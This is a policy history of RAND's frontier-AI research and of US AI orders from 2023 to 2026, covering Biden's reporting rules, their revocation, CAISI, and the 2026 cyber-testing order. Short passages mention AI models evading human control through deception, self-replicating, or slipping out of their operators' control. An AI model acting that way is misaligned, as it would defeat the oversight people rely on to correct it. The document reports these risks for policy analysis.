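# How RAND's research on frontier AI risk changed after the 2025 change of US administration

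## RAND's frontier AI centres and the turns in US AI policy from 2023 to 2026

RAND is an American nonprofit research organisation that advises governments, above all the US government, on defence, security and social policy. It grew out of a US Army Air Forces project of the 1940s and has been independent since 1948. Some of its staff now work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. They have done this work under two administrations with very different policies on these models. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an order requiring companies that build such models to report to the government. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy.

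Judging whether RAND's research changed with US policy requires knowing who at RAND writes about AI, who funds that work, and what the two administrations ordered. The orders are easy to get wrong because they are long and often known only in simplified form.

### RAND and its AI centres

RAND does much of its work for federal clients. It manages several federally funded research and development centres, each of which serves a government department under a long-term contract, and the department has a large say in what the researchers study. The oldest is Project AIR FORCE, which serves the Air Force. Most of RAND's frontier AI research is funded differently. Its main AI centre initiates much of its own research and pays for it with donors' money, so this work does not need a government commission. It can therefore continue when an election changes the government's priorities, while teams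 on contract follow their clients. But the AI researchers also want officials to read their work, and many of those officials were new after January 2025.

RAND's AI work belongs to its Global and Emerging Risks division, which also covers biological threats, climate change and strategic competition. The division has centres on China and on American grand strategy as well. The division's donors include Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

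The division began with two centres, the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) and the Meselson Center, which RAND merged on 1 October 2025 into the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND said in its announcement that TASP had studied how "high-consequence, dual-use technologies", including AI and biotechnology, alter global competition and the threats that countries face. (Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military uses.) The Meselson Center had worked on reducing risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. RAND described CAST more vaguely, saying it would combine policy analysis with technical expertise and help decision-makers "navigate global emerging threats".

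RAND's wording does not support a political reading of the merger, which came ten weeks after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. RAND's description of the old centre mentions competition between countries, but its description of the new one does not use the word "competition". RAND presents the merger as a way to bring two areas of work together, which is plausible because TASP already counted biotechnology among its subjects. However, RAND wrote this summary of TASP retrospectively, in October 2025, so it is weak evidence of how the centre presented itself in 2023.

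CAST now lists eight research areas. Three concern biology: the intersection of AI and biotechnology, resilience against biological catastrophes, and mirror life, which refers to hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that might endanger all other life. Four others are AI security, AI's demand for energy, technology policy, and compute, the computing power used to train and run models. The eighth is a project to build AI analysts that would do CAST's own research at machine speed. No area's title includes loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. RAND still uses the language of safety for one initiative, Canary, which CAST runs with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. RAND describes Canary's aim as safer frontier AI through risk evaluation and biosecurity research.

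A separate centre deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. It started as an initiative inside TASP and now stands beside CAST in the division, with its own director, Joel Predd. According to its web page, *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, it aims to help decision-makers prepare for AGI's effects on national security and geopolitics. Its staff have run hundreds of "Day After" games, simulations in which policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners respond to a disruption caused by advanced AI. Gifts and RAND's own operating income fund the centre, and RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. The promotion from initiative to centre is the strongest sign in RAND's organisation chart of a possible turn towards geopolitics, although the interest already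 existed in TASP.

### Executive Order 14110

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted, and the next president can revoke it. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which RAND had helped to shape, was therefore open to challenge over its legal authority and to revocation.

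The order was also very broad. AGORA's archive copy, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), covers fraud, discrimination, workers' rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI, as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. It calls these "dual-use foundation models" and defines them as models with broad uses and at least tens of billions of parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights, that make up a trained model). They also had to be good, or easy to make good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety.

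Three examples followed. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might find and exploit software flaws across a wide range of targets. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Neither the 2025 Action Plan nor the June 2026 order includes anything like this third example among the hazards it lists.

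The order's main tool was a reporting requirement, which Biden directed the Commerce Department to impose under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the department about their current and planned training runs, who held their models' weights, and how they guarded them, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, the results had to cover help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model replicating itself.

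Until the department set its own conditions, the reporting requirement in Biden's order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters and their locations. These clauses did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model.

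Another section covered biology. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and the Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. The White House science office had to draw up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, which laboratories buy from commercial suppliers. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Grantees could show this with, for example, an attestation from the supplier.

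Biden's "safety" order was already largely a security order. It drew its authority over companies from a national-defence statute and put weapons and cyberattacks first among the dangers of the largest models. The parts least related to security, such as those on discrimination and labour, concerned AI in general and had little to do with frontier models.

### Revocation, a new name, and the Action Plan

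Trump cancelled the order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 earlier presidential actions. The AI order is number 59 on the list, between an order on Covid-19 vaccination requirements and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The preamble criticises diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy but does not mention AI.

Trump gave his reasons for the revocation three days later, on 23 January, in Executive Order 14179. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, makes it national policy to preserve and extend the country's "global AI dominance", for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human well-being. Trump gave advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review what agencies had done under Biden's order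 and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. A measure against biological misuse, for example, could survive if nobody found it an obstacle to dominance. Trump's rhetoric was less selective. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December 2025 order also published in the Federal Register, describes the revocation as the end of an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

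The Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 3 June 2025, between the January orders and the plan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but the tasks listed in the statement are less of a break from the institute's work than this sounds. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those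 of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

Observers disagreed about what the new name meant. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a piece for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under another name. MacKenzie is closer to right about testing, since cyber, biological and chemical dangers all stayed on the list. But the word "demonstrable" supports Carvao's reading, because it leaves little room for dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as a future loss of control.

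The plan appeared on 23 July 2025. The government's web version, *America's AI Action Plan*, opens with a "race to achieve global dominance" and sorts its recommendations into three pillars: accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Much of the first pillar is deregulation. In the full text, available as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration says Biden's order foreshadowed "an onerous regulatory regime". It asks NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, and asks agencies to consider limiting AI funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective.

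The later pages still address safety, although the earlier ones suggest that the administration had dropped it, and many people said so. In the third pillar's section on frontier models, the administration accepts that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI is to evaluate models for those risks in partnership with their developers. The argument is that American models lead the world, so the dangers in them are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess.

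The plan is stricter on biology than Biden's 2023 order in one respect. It recommends that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA that screen orders and verify customers. It calls for enforcing this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", the mechanism the 2023 order had suggested. The White House science office is also to arrange for suppliers to share data so that they can spot suspicious buyers.

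Under the plan, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies are to help leading AI developers protect their work against hackers and insiders. Data centres for military and intelligence use must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The plan calls for new technical standards for this purpose, with help where appropriate from federally funded research and development centres, the kind of institution that RAND manages. It also proposes to expand export controls, with features on advanced chips that would verify their location, new controls on the component systems of chip-making equipment, and pressure on allies to match American rules, including secondary tariffs if they do not.

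There is even a section on interpretability and control, the research that tries to explain why a model behaves as it does and to keep it within bounds. The section acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and recommends a programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder. Its reason is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. A researcher in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, could have asked for the same programme because such models might deceive their makers.

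All of these are recommendations to agencies. None restores the requirement that companies report on their training runs and tests, which was the part of Biden's order that most directly affected frontier developers.

### The partial return of oversight in 2026

Trump moved partway back towards oversight on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order is mostly about cybersecurity. In it, he tells agencies to harden government networks and asks the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with companies, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. A section on frontier models sets up a classified process for measuring how capable a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency can designate a model a "covered frontier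 model" if its capabilities exceed a threshold, which the order does not specify.

Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Under the order, none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Since 2023, the government has moved from measuring compute to measuring capability, which is closer to the risks that concern it. However, the scope is much narrower because the order considers only cyber capability and not biological weapons.

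In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service found that certain tasks in the new order are similar to tasks in Biden's. It also described an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting models against cyberattack. This contrast is somewhat overstated, since much of Biden's order concerned weapons, hacking and the protection of model weights. The Service noted that a voluntary scheme may leave gaps, because developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and a 30-day review might be too short to find the risks. It also reported that the administration had required Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government was willing to use compulsion in a particular case even though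 the general scheme was voluntary.

Three days after the order, on 5 June, Trump signed a national security memorandum on the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described it as a push for faster adoption and protection against foreign theft. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces a Biden memorandum and has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It gives defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure the companies' most advanced technology. This help may include intelligence about threats, staff vetting and better protection for data centres. One threat it names is malicious distillation, in which an outsider uses a model's outputs to train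 a copy.

This memorandum returns to the subject of control in a military setting. It requires every AI system that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An author worried about loss of control could accept that definition. But the same pillar also covers a different hazard by requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially alter a system on which American forces depend. A supplier who switches a model off in wartime is therefore as much a concern as a model that goes wrong. The memorandum justifies this by citing the chain of command.

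On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that it includes independent audits and safeguards against unintended access to computer systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

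On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and that it answers to the president and his chief of staff. The task force is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead in AI, and to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Trump's announcement did not mention any power to test models or hold them back. By choosing Clayton, the administration made the head of the intelligence community its senior official in charge of AI.

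### Hazard, remedy and justification

A policy paper on AI usually identifies a hazard, proposes a remedy for a government or company to carry out, and gives officials a reason why they in particular should act. When the government changes, any of these may change without the others. A claim such as "RAND's work became more hawkish" or "RAND dropped safety" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which one changed.

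In two areas of federal policy, the remedy changed while the hazard stayed the same. The hazard with synthetic DNA in 2025 was still a malicious person ordering the ingredients of a pathogen, but the proposed remedy became firmer. For the cyber capabilities of frontier models, the approach to testing went from compulsory reporting to voluntary access. Human control is harder to classify. Biden's order treated a model's escape from oversight as a danger to the public, whereas the 2026 memorandum calls for much the same technical property so that commanders can rely on their tools. It is debatable whether the hazard has changed or only the reason for caring about it.

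The most common pattern is reframing, in which the hazard stays the same, often along with its remedy, but the justification changes. Suppose a researcher in 2023 urged companies to secure their model weights because terrorists might misuse a stolen model, and in 2026 urged the same security measures because China might gain from one. The new justification changes who could be persuaded to pay for the measures. It also changes which cases the argument leaves out, since a worry about China gives a company no reason to fear its own model.

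Applying the test to RAND requires care with dates, because a report published in spring 2025 may rest on research from the year before and so may not be a response to the new administration. Models also became much more capable during this period, and better evidence of a danger can change a researcher's recommendations under any president. Several centres and many researchers produce RAND's AI work, so a new emphasis may only mean that a different team wrote the paper. The most useful evidence is a security argument that RAND was already making before January 2025, which the new administration cannot have caused, or a public-safety argument that RAND continued to make afterwards, when the White House had little interest in such arguments.

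## Reporting rules for large AI models

On 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed his executive order on AI, Jeff Alstott of RAND gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations on powerful AI systems. Most would have put legal duties on private companies. RAND staff also gave the White House technical help with the order, and much of what Alstott recommended appeared in section 4, on safety and security, usually in a weaker form. That section relied mainly on compulsory reporting by developers. The reporting requirement was more exposed to a change of government than most policies RAND's researchers argued for, because it depended on Biden's order and the next president objected to it.

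### Alstott's six recommendations

Alstott worked on technology and national security at the National Security Council and the White House science office before joining RAND. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he warned that broadly capable AI could speed up the design and spread of biological, cyber and nuclear weapons and of "progressively more general intelligence". He was giving his own opinions, not RAND's.

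Alstott wanted government oversight when a developer gathers thousands of advanced chips in one place, during the long, expensive training run, and when the model is released. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. He also wanted separate measures for companies that make synthetic DNA. He told the senators that oversight would make American companies more competitive because their products would be safer and more reliable.

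The table sets his recommendations beside the closest parts of section 4, in AGORA's copy of the order.

| Alstott, September 2023 | Section 4, October 2023 | Missing from section 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of large computing clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) report them, secure them, and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second; Commerce proposes rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | A security standard for clusters; checks on American customers |
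| 2. Developers of frontier models, perhaps those above 10²⁶ operations, protect them from theft and leaks | Developers above 10²⁶ operations tell Commerce what protections they have | A duty to have any particular protection |
| 3. Independent assessors examine frontier models before and during training and before release; unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of their red-team tests; the Energy Department builds its own testing tools | The independent assessor; the power to hold a model back |
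| 4. A legal safe harbour lets companies and government share safety and security problems | Nothing equivalent | The whole recommendation |
| 5. Sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it verify their customers | A White House framework encourages suppliers to screen customers; federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow it | A duty on suppliers that covers all their sales |
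| 6. Suppliers screen all synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for danger | The same framework sets criteria for dangerous sequences; Homeland Security stress-tests the screening | A general duty to screen; the length threshold |

Alstott and Biden's order match most closely on the figure of 10²⁶ operations, which Alstott described as several times larger than any AI system yet made. The order was more lenient than Alstott on clusters. Ten thousand chips would reach the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second only if each chip performed 10¹⁶. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so an owner would have needed roughly 100,000 H100s before having to report the cluster. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under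 twelve days.

The gap is widest in the third recommendation. Alstott compared the assessment he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, in which the agency can refuse a launch. When senators questioned him, he said that no part of government had clear responsibility for an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed, and that whichever agency Congress chose would need the authority to say "we are not going to let that AI go out" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023).

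Biden probably could not have created that power by executive order, but the senators Alstott was addressing could have done so through legislation. Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the testimony had underscored his fright about AI, but he doubted that senators understood the subject well enough to write the safeguards. The Senate did not write them, and only a duty to supply information remained.

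### A survey of the defence industry

The reporting requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand records from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. Alstott had suggested the bureau as one of four places where Congress might put its new authority.

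On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning to build very large models. It then proposed a rule for a permanent system, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September. Developers and cluster owners would report every quarter on the past three months and their plans for the next six. A company that no longer met the conditions would have to keep filing until it had reported no changes in seven quarterly reports. The bureau would treat everything it received as confidential.

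The reports would cover the subjects listed in Biden's order. The order set an interim threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. These models tend to be more directly relevant to biological hazards than general chatbots but far smaller, so a single threshold high enough to exempt ordinary developers would have missed them.

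Counting operations lets a developer know before training starts whether a model will exceed the threshold. But the measure is crude, because a better training method can produce a more dangerous model with less computing. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to keep the reporting conditions up to date.

The bureau justified collecting the information on defence grounds, although the policy later became known as a safety regulation. It argued first that American defence manufacturers would need to build these models into their products to remain internationally competitive, so the government had to know who was making the models. It then argued that a model that behaved unpredictably inside military equipment could injure or kill people, and that enemies might disable or manipulate a model on which the armed forces relied. Last, it raised the danger that had worried Alstott most,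 that foreign adversaries or terrorists would use the models to make weapons, and it tied even this danger to investment in the defence industry.

Some of this was surely legally necessary, because officials who use the Defense Production Act have to connect their questions to industrial capacity. But the competitive justification for monitoring frontier developers was still in print four months before Trump returned to office. Trump's officials shared the bureau's interest in defence and competitiveness but objected to making companies report, so the justification did not save the policy. A researcher who defended mandatory reporting on national security grounds in 2025 would have been repeating an argument the bureau had already made.

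### Politico, the House and Senator Cruz

The argument over RAND's part in the order began in December 2023, when Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that RAND had helped to write it. *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, Best of AI's summary of the story, cites an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, and lists the reporting requirements among the provisions that RAND had advanced. Liberty Nation, a conservative news site, quoted the researcher's complaint that RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key provisions. The researcher distinguished technical assistance, in which a think tank helps an administration draft its own priorities, from an "influence operation", in which the think tank supplies the priorities.

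In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, an interview for Politico's technology newsletter (Schreckinger, 2023), Bordelon objected more narrowly to the links that Alstott and Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and effort and has come to focus heavily on AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a RAND donor, was also aligned with the movement, and some RAND employees shared his concern. Bordelon said it was not necessarily uncommon for White House officials to move to a think tank and keep advising the government. He also reported a complaint that evidence for the catastrophic risks was thin and that attention to them came at the expense of privacy, bias and copyright.

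RAND replied that its funders do not influence its recommendations. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said its purpose was to do research and share it with policymakers. RAND did not deny in either reply that it had helped with Biden's executive order.

Members of Congress from both parties raised a different complaint in the same week. On 14 December, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, including the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Their letter concerned NIST's plan to award research grants connected with its new AI Safety Institute, apparently without a competition. They said outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and fail to support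 their claims.

The letter did not name the groups, but two people with knowledge of the plan told Politico that RAND was one. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* also reported that the lawmakers had cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as a worrying example of work without academic peer review. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decision. RAND did not respond to Politico's questions. The lawmakers' criticism was the more serious one for a research organisation, because it concerned the quality of the evidence and came from both Democrats and Republicans.

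By the following summer the dispute was more partisan. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already asked four agencies for documents about outside experts working on Biden's AI policy, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024). On 13 September 2024, two days after the reporting rule appeared, he wrote to Matheny and accused RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order, and section 4 in particular (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He said RAND had close ties to AI companies that would benefit. He also said it had earlier helped the administration censor Americans on social media, and he presented the order as a continuation of that censorship.

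Cruz gave RAND two weeks to answer. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists his five requests, which included every meeting between RAND and federal employees from June to the start of November 2023 and all the research RAND had given the government since Biden took office.

### How well the charges hold up

Cruz was right that RAND had a part in the order. He wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed it, and RAND has never disowned the work. A year later, a RAND spokesperson said in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (2025) that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it.

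That account conflicts with the summary of Politico's story, in which Matheny and Alstott both took part in the drafting. It also leaves open who had the idea first, which is what Politico's source cared about, and similar wording cannot settle that. Alstott published his recommendations before the order existed, so RAND clearly did more than help with drafting. But officials may have asked for help because they already wanted rules of this kind, and Alstott had recently been their colleague.

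The letter exaggerates in claiming that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Section 4 covers five of his six subjects, and on each one Biden adopted something weaker than Alstott had proposed. The order omits the safe harbour. It also omits the power to stop a release, which reduces the third recommendation to a request for test results. It would be fairer to say that the RAND researcher influenced much of what the frontier-model clauses covered but had less influence on how strict they were.

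Cruz's information about Anthropic was out of date. He wrote that Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the announcement Cruz cited, names Matheny among the first trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. But Matheny left in December 2023, nine months before Cruz's letter. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the discussion site *LessWrong*, quotes the company's explanation that he stepped down to pre-empt conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work.

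The correction helps RAND less than it might seem to, because Matheny was an Anthropic trustee in October 2023, the period that matters most for a conflict of interest. That month, the White House finished an order that would require Anthropic and its competitors to report to the government. His departure suggests that he saw the problem too, though only after the order was issued.

Cruz also argued that the order would protect established companies by discouraging new ones. But the reporting threshold was a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which was larger than any attempted by 2023. Only the richest developers could expect to reach it soon, so the paperwork would have fallen on established companies first. Cruz did not mention the threshold when he described the government monitoring every company that was even considering an AI model. A stronger objection is that a threshold fixed in 2023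 would catch smaller firms as computing became cheaper. Commerce could have raised the threshold but did not have to.

The censorship charge is the weakest one against the reporting rules. Alstott's testimony does not mention misinformation. The rules would have given Commerce test results but no power to change what a model could say. One item on the list of tests, the use of software "to influence real or virtual events", is vague enough to include propaganda, and elsewhere in the order Biden wanted labels on AI-generated content. Both provisions fall short of letting the government decide what Americans may see and share.

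### What happened to the recommendations after January 2025

The duty to report training runs, test results and computing clusters ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. The Commerce Department had not yet finalized its proposed rule, so there was no final regulation to repeal. Biden had based the order's cloud provisions partly on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, to address foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. The revocation removed the instruction to report foreign customers' AI training but did not change Executive Order 13984.

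Alstott's other recommendations did better, though mostly as voluntary measures. He had wanted the law to require developers to protect their models, but the 2025 Action Plan offered them government help to do so. The plan was stricter than Biden had been on synthetic DNA, at least for institutions that receive federal research money. Biden had not adopted Alstott's safe harbour, which would have given developers legal protection for admitting that their own models were unsafe. The plan did not include that protection either, but it recommended a loosely related measure, a centre led by the Department of Homeland Security through which operators of critical infrastructure would share information about threats to AI security.

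Testing continued through 2025 under voluntary agreements between developers and CAISI. In the spring of 2026, officials became alarmed that Anthropic's Mythos and similar models could find and exploit software flaws. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) described the administration as turning towards the kind of oversight it had criticised under Biden. The advocacy group Encode noted press reports that the White House was considering government testing and approval before any release. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, said on television that risky models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

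Hassett's comparison with drug approval closely resembles Alstott's comparison with rocket launches. For a few weeks, the Trump White House was discussing a stricter rule than Biden ever imposed, which resembled RAND's 2023 proposal more than anything in the revoked order. The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 was much weaker, because developers may decline to take part. Alstott's assessments would have started before training, covered biological as well as cyber risks, and ended in a decision that bound the company.

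They would also have been independent. Under the 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified standard and then decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the agencies to catch errors. She proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, since their contracts restrict outside work and they take no money from the developers. The government would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. Three years after Alstott's testimony, the independence he asked for had been proposed but not adopted.

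The strongest action of 2026, the forced suspension of Anthropic's model, took place outside the voluntary scheme. Alstott had told the Senate that some agency should be able to force such a suspension, but he had imagined one with technical staff and clear legal responsibility. An intervention in a single case also gives other developers little idea of what would trigger the next one.

These reversals had much more to do with Mythos's capabilities than with anything RAND published. It is less clear whether RAND's researchers kept pressing for compulsory reports after the government abandoned them. RAND's statement to Fox News in September 2025 suggests they may not have. The spokesperson said that much of RAND's analysis concerned key parts of Trump's Action Plan, and listed AI evaluations, secure data centres, energy, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Apart from energy, the list overlaps heavily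 with Alstott's testimony, but it omits reporting. The spokesperson also said that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI.

RAND had good reason to present itself this way. The Fox article cast Matheny as a Biden appointee who might obstruct Trump's agenda. The scrutiny continued in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* examined how he had recruited staff while working in the White House. A spokesperson answering hostile questions will stress whatever the current government likes, so the statement is better evidence of RAND's public relations than of its research.

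A formal comment on the Action Plan would have been more informative, but RAND is not known to have submitted one. The White House invited comments between 6 February and 15 March 2025, and NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068. RAND's apparent absence may mean little, since it has contracts and contacts throughout the government and can reach officials without a public consultation.

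### Disinformation

Cruz's letter also attacked an April 2024 RAND paper unrelated to training thresholds. In it, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra discussed the threat that generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, posed to trustworthy information. According to the passages quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee letter, they feared both deliberate deception and the accidental spread of falsehoods. They wanted Congress to consider something more permanent than Biden's order because a new president could overturn it.

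One option Helmus and Chandra proposed was a legal requirement for basic content moderation on AI platforms. The rules would cover how companies moderated, for example through standards for training data or filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Another option was to make developers liable for their models' content. Cruz took the paper as evidence that RAND was shifting its research to support Biden's order. The free-speech objection to filters is reasonable, since a law requiring them affects what a model will say even if it leaves the details to the company. But Helmus and Chandra were proposing that Congress legislate openly, which is hard to reconcile with a secret censorship programme.

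Their prediction about the order came true nine months later, and their subject, misinformation, fared worse than any of Alstott's. The Action Plan told NIST to remove misinformation from its guidance on AI risk, though the plan did include measures against fake AI-generated evidence in court. Officials can call biological weapons a national security threat under either party, but misinformation had been a Republican grievance since the pandemic, and Republicans had come to object to the word itself.

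False information does not appear among the research areas of the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, or in the list that RAND gave to Fox News, but this does not prove that RAND abandoned the subject. Some of its earlier work on false information came from its homeland security division, which the Department of Homeland Security pays to study questions the department chooses. Cruz's letter cites two such contracts, from September 2021 and June 2022. A footnote in the letter adds that the Biden administration froze millions of dollars for this kind of research in the summer of 2022, two and a half years before Trump returned to office, after a public outcry over a planned Disinformation Governance Board.

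RAND continued to discuss AI's effects on ordinary users, even when they had no obvious place in a plan for American dominance. Fox News reported that RAND warned on social media in 2025 that people were turning to chatbots as "pseudo-therapists" on an unprecedented scale.

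## Artificial general intelligence as five national security problems

On 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which sorted the dangers of AGI into five problems for American defence planners. On 25 March, Mitre, who directs RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, presented the list to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee in written testimony with the same title (Mitre, 2025). Alstott had asked a different Senate committee in September 2023 to place legal duties on AI developers. Mitre's testimony was about more powerful AI, but he asked for no such duties.

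Mitre argued only that AGI was plausible enough to plan for, and did not predict when it would arrive. He asked the senators to imagine that, within a few years, a leading company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. Such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace, and Mitre asked how the government would respond.

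### The five problems

Mitre's list begins with "wonder weapons", decisive capabilities that AGI might suddenly give to whoever has it first. His example is a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyber defences that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the enemy unable to hit back. In a June 2025 talk for Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a Pentagon research programme, he added the example of a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out. He also said that no such weapon yet existed, according to SMA's summary, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025).

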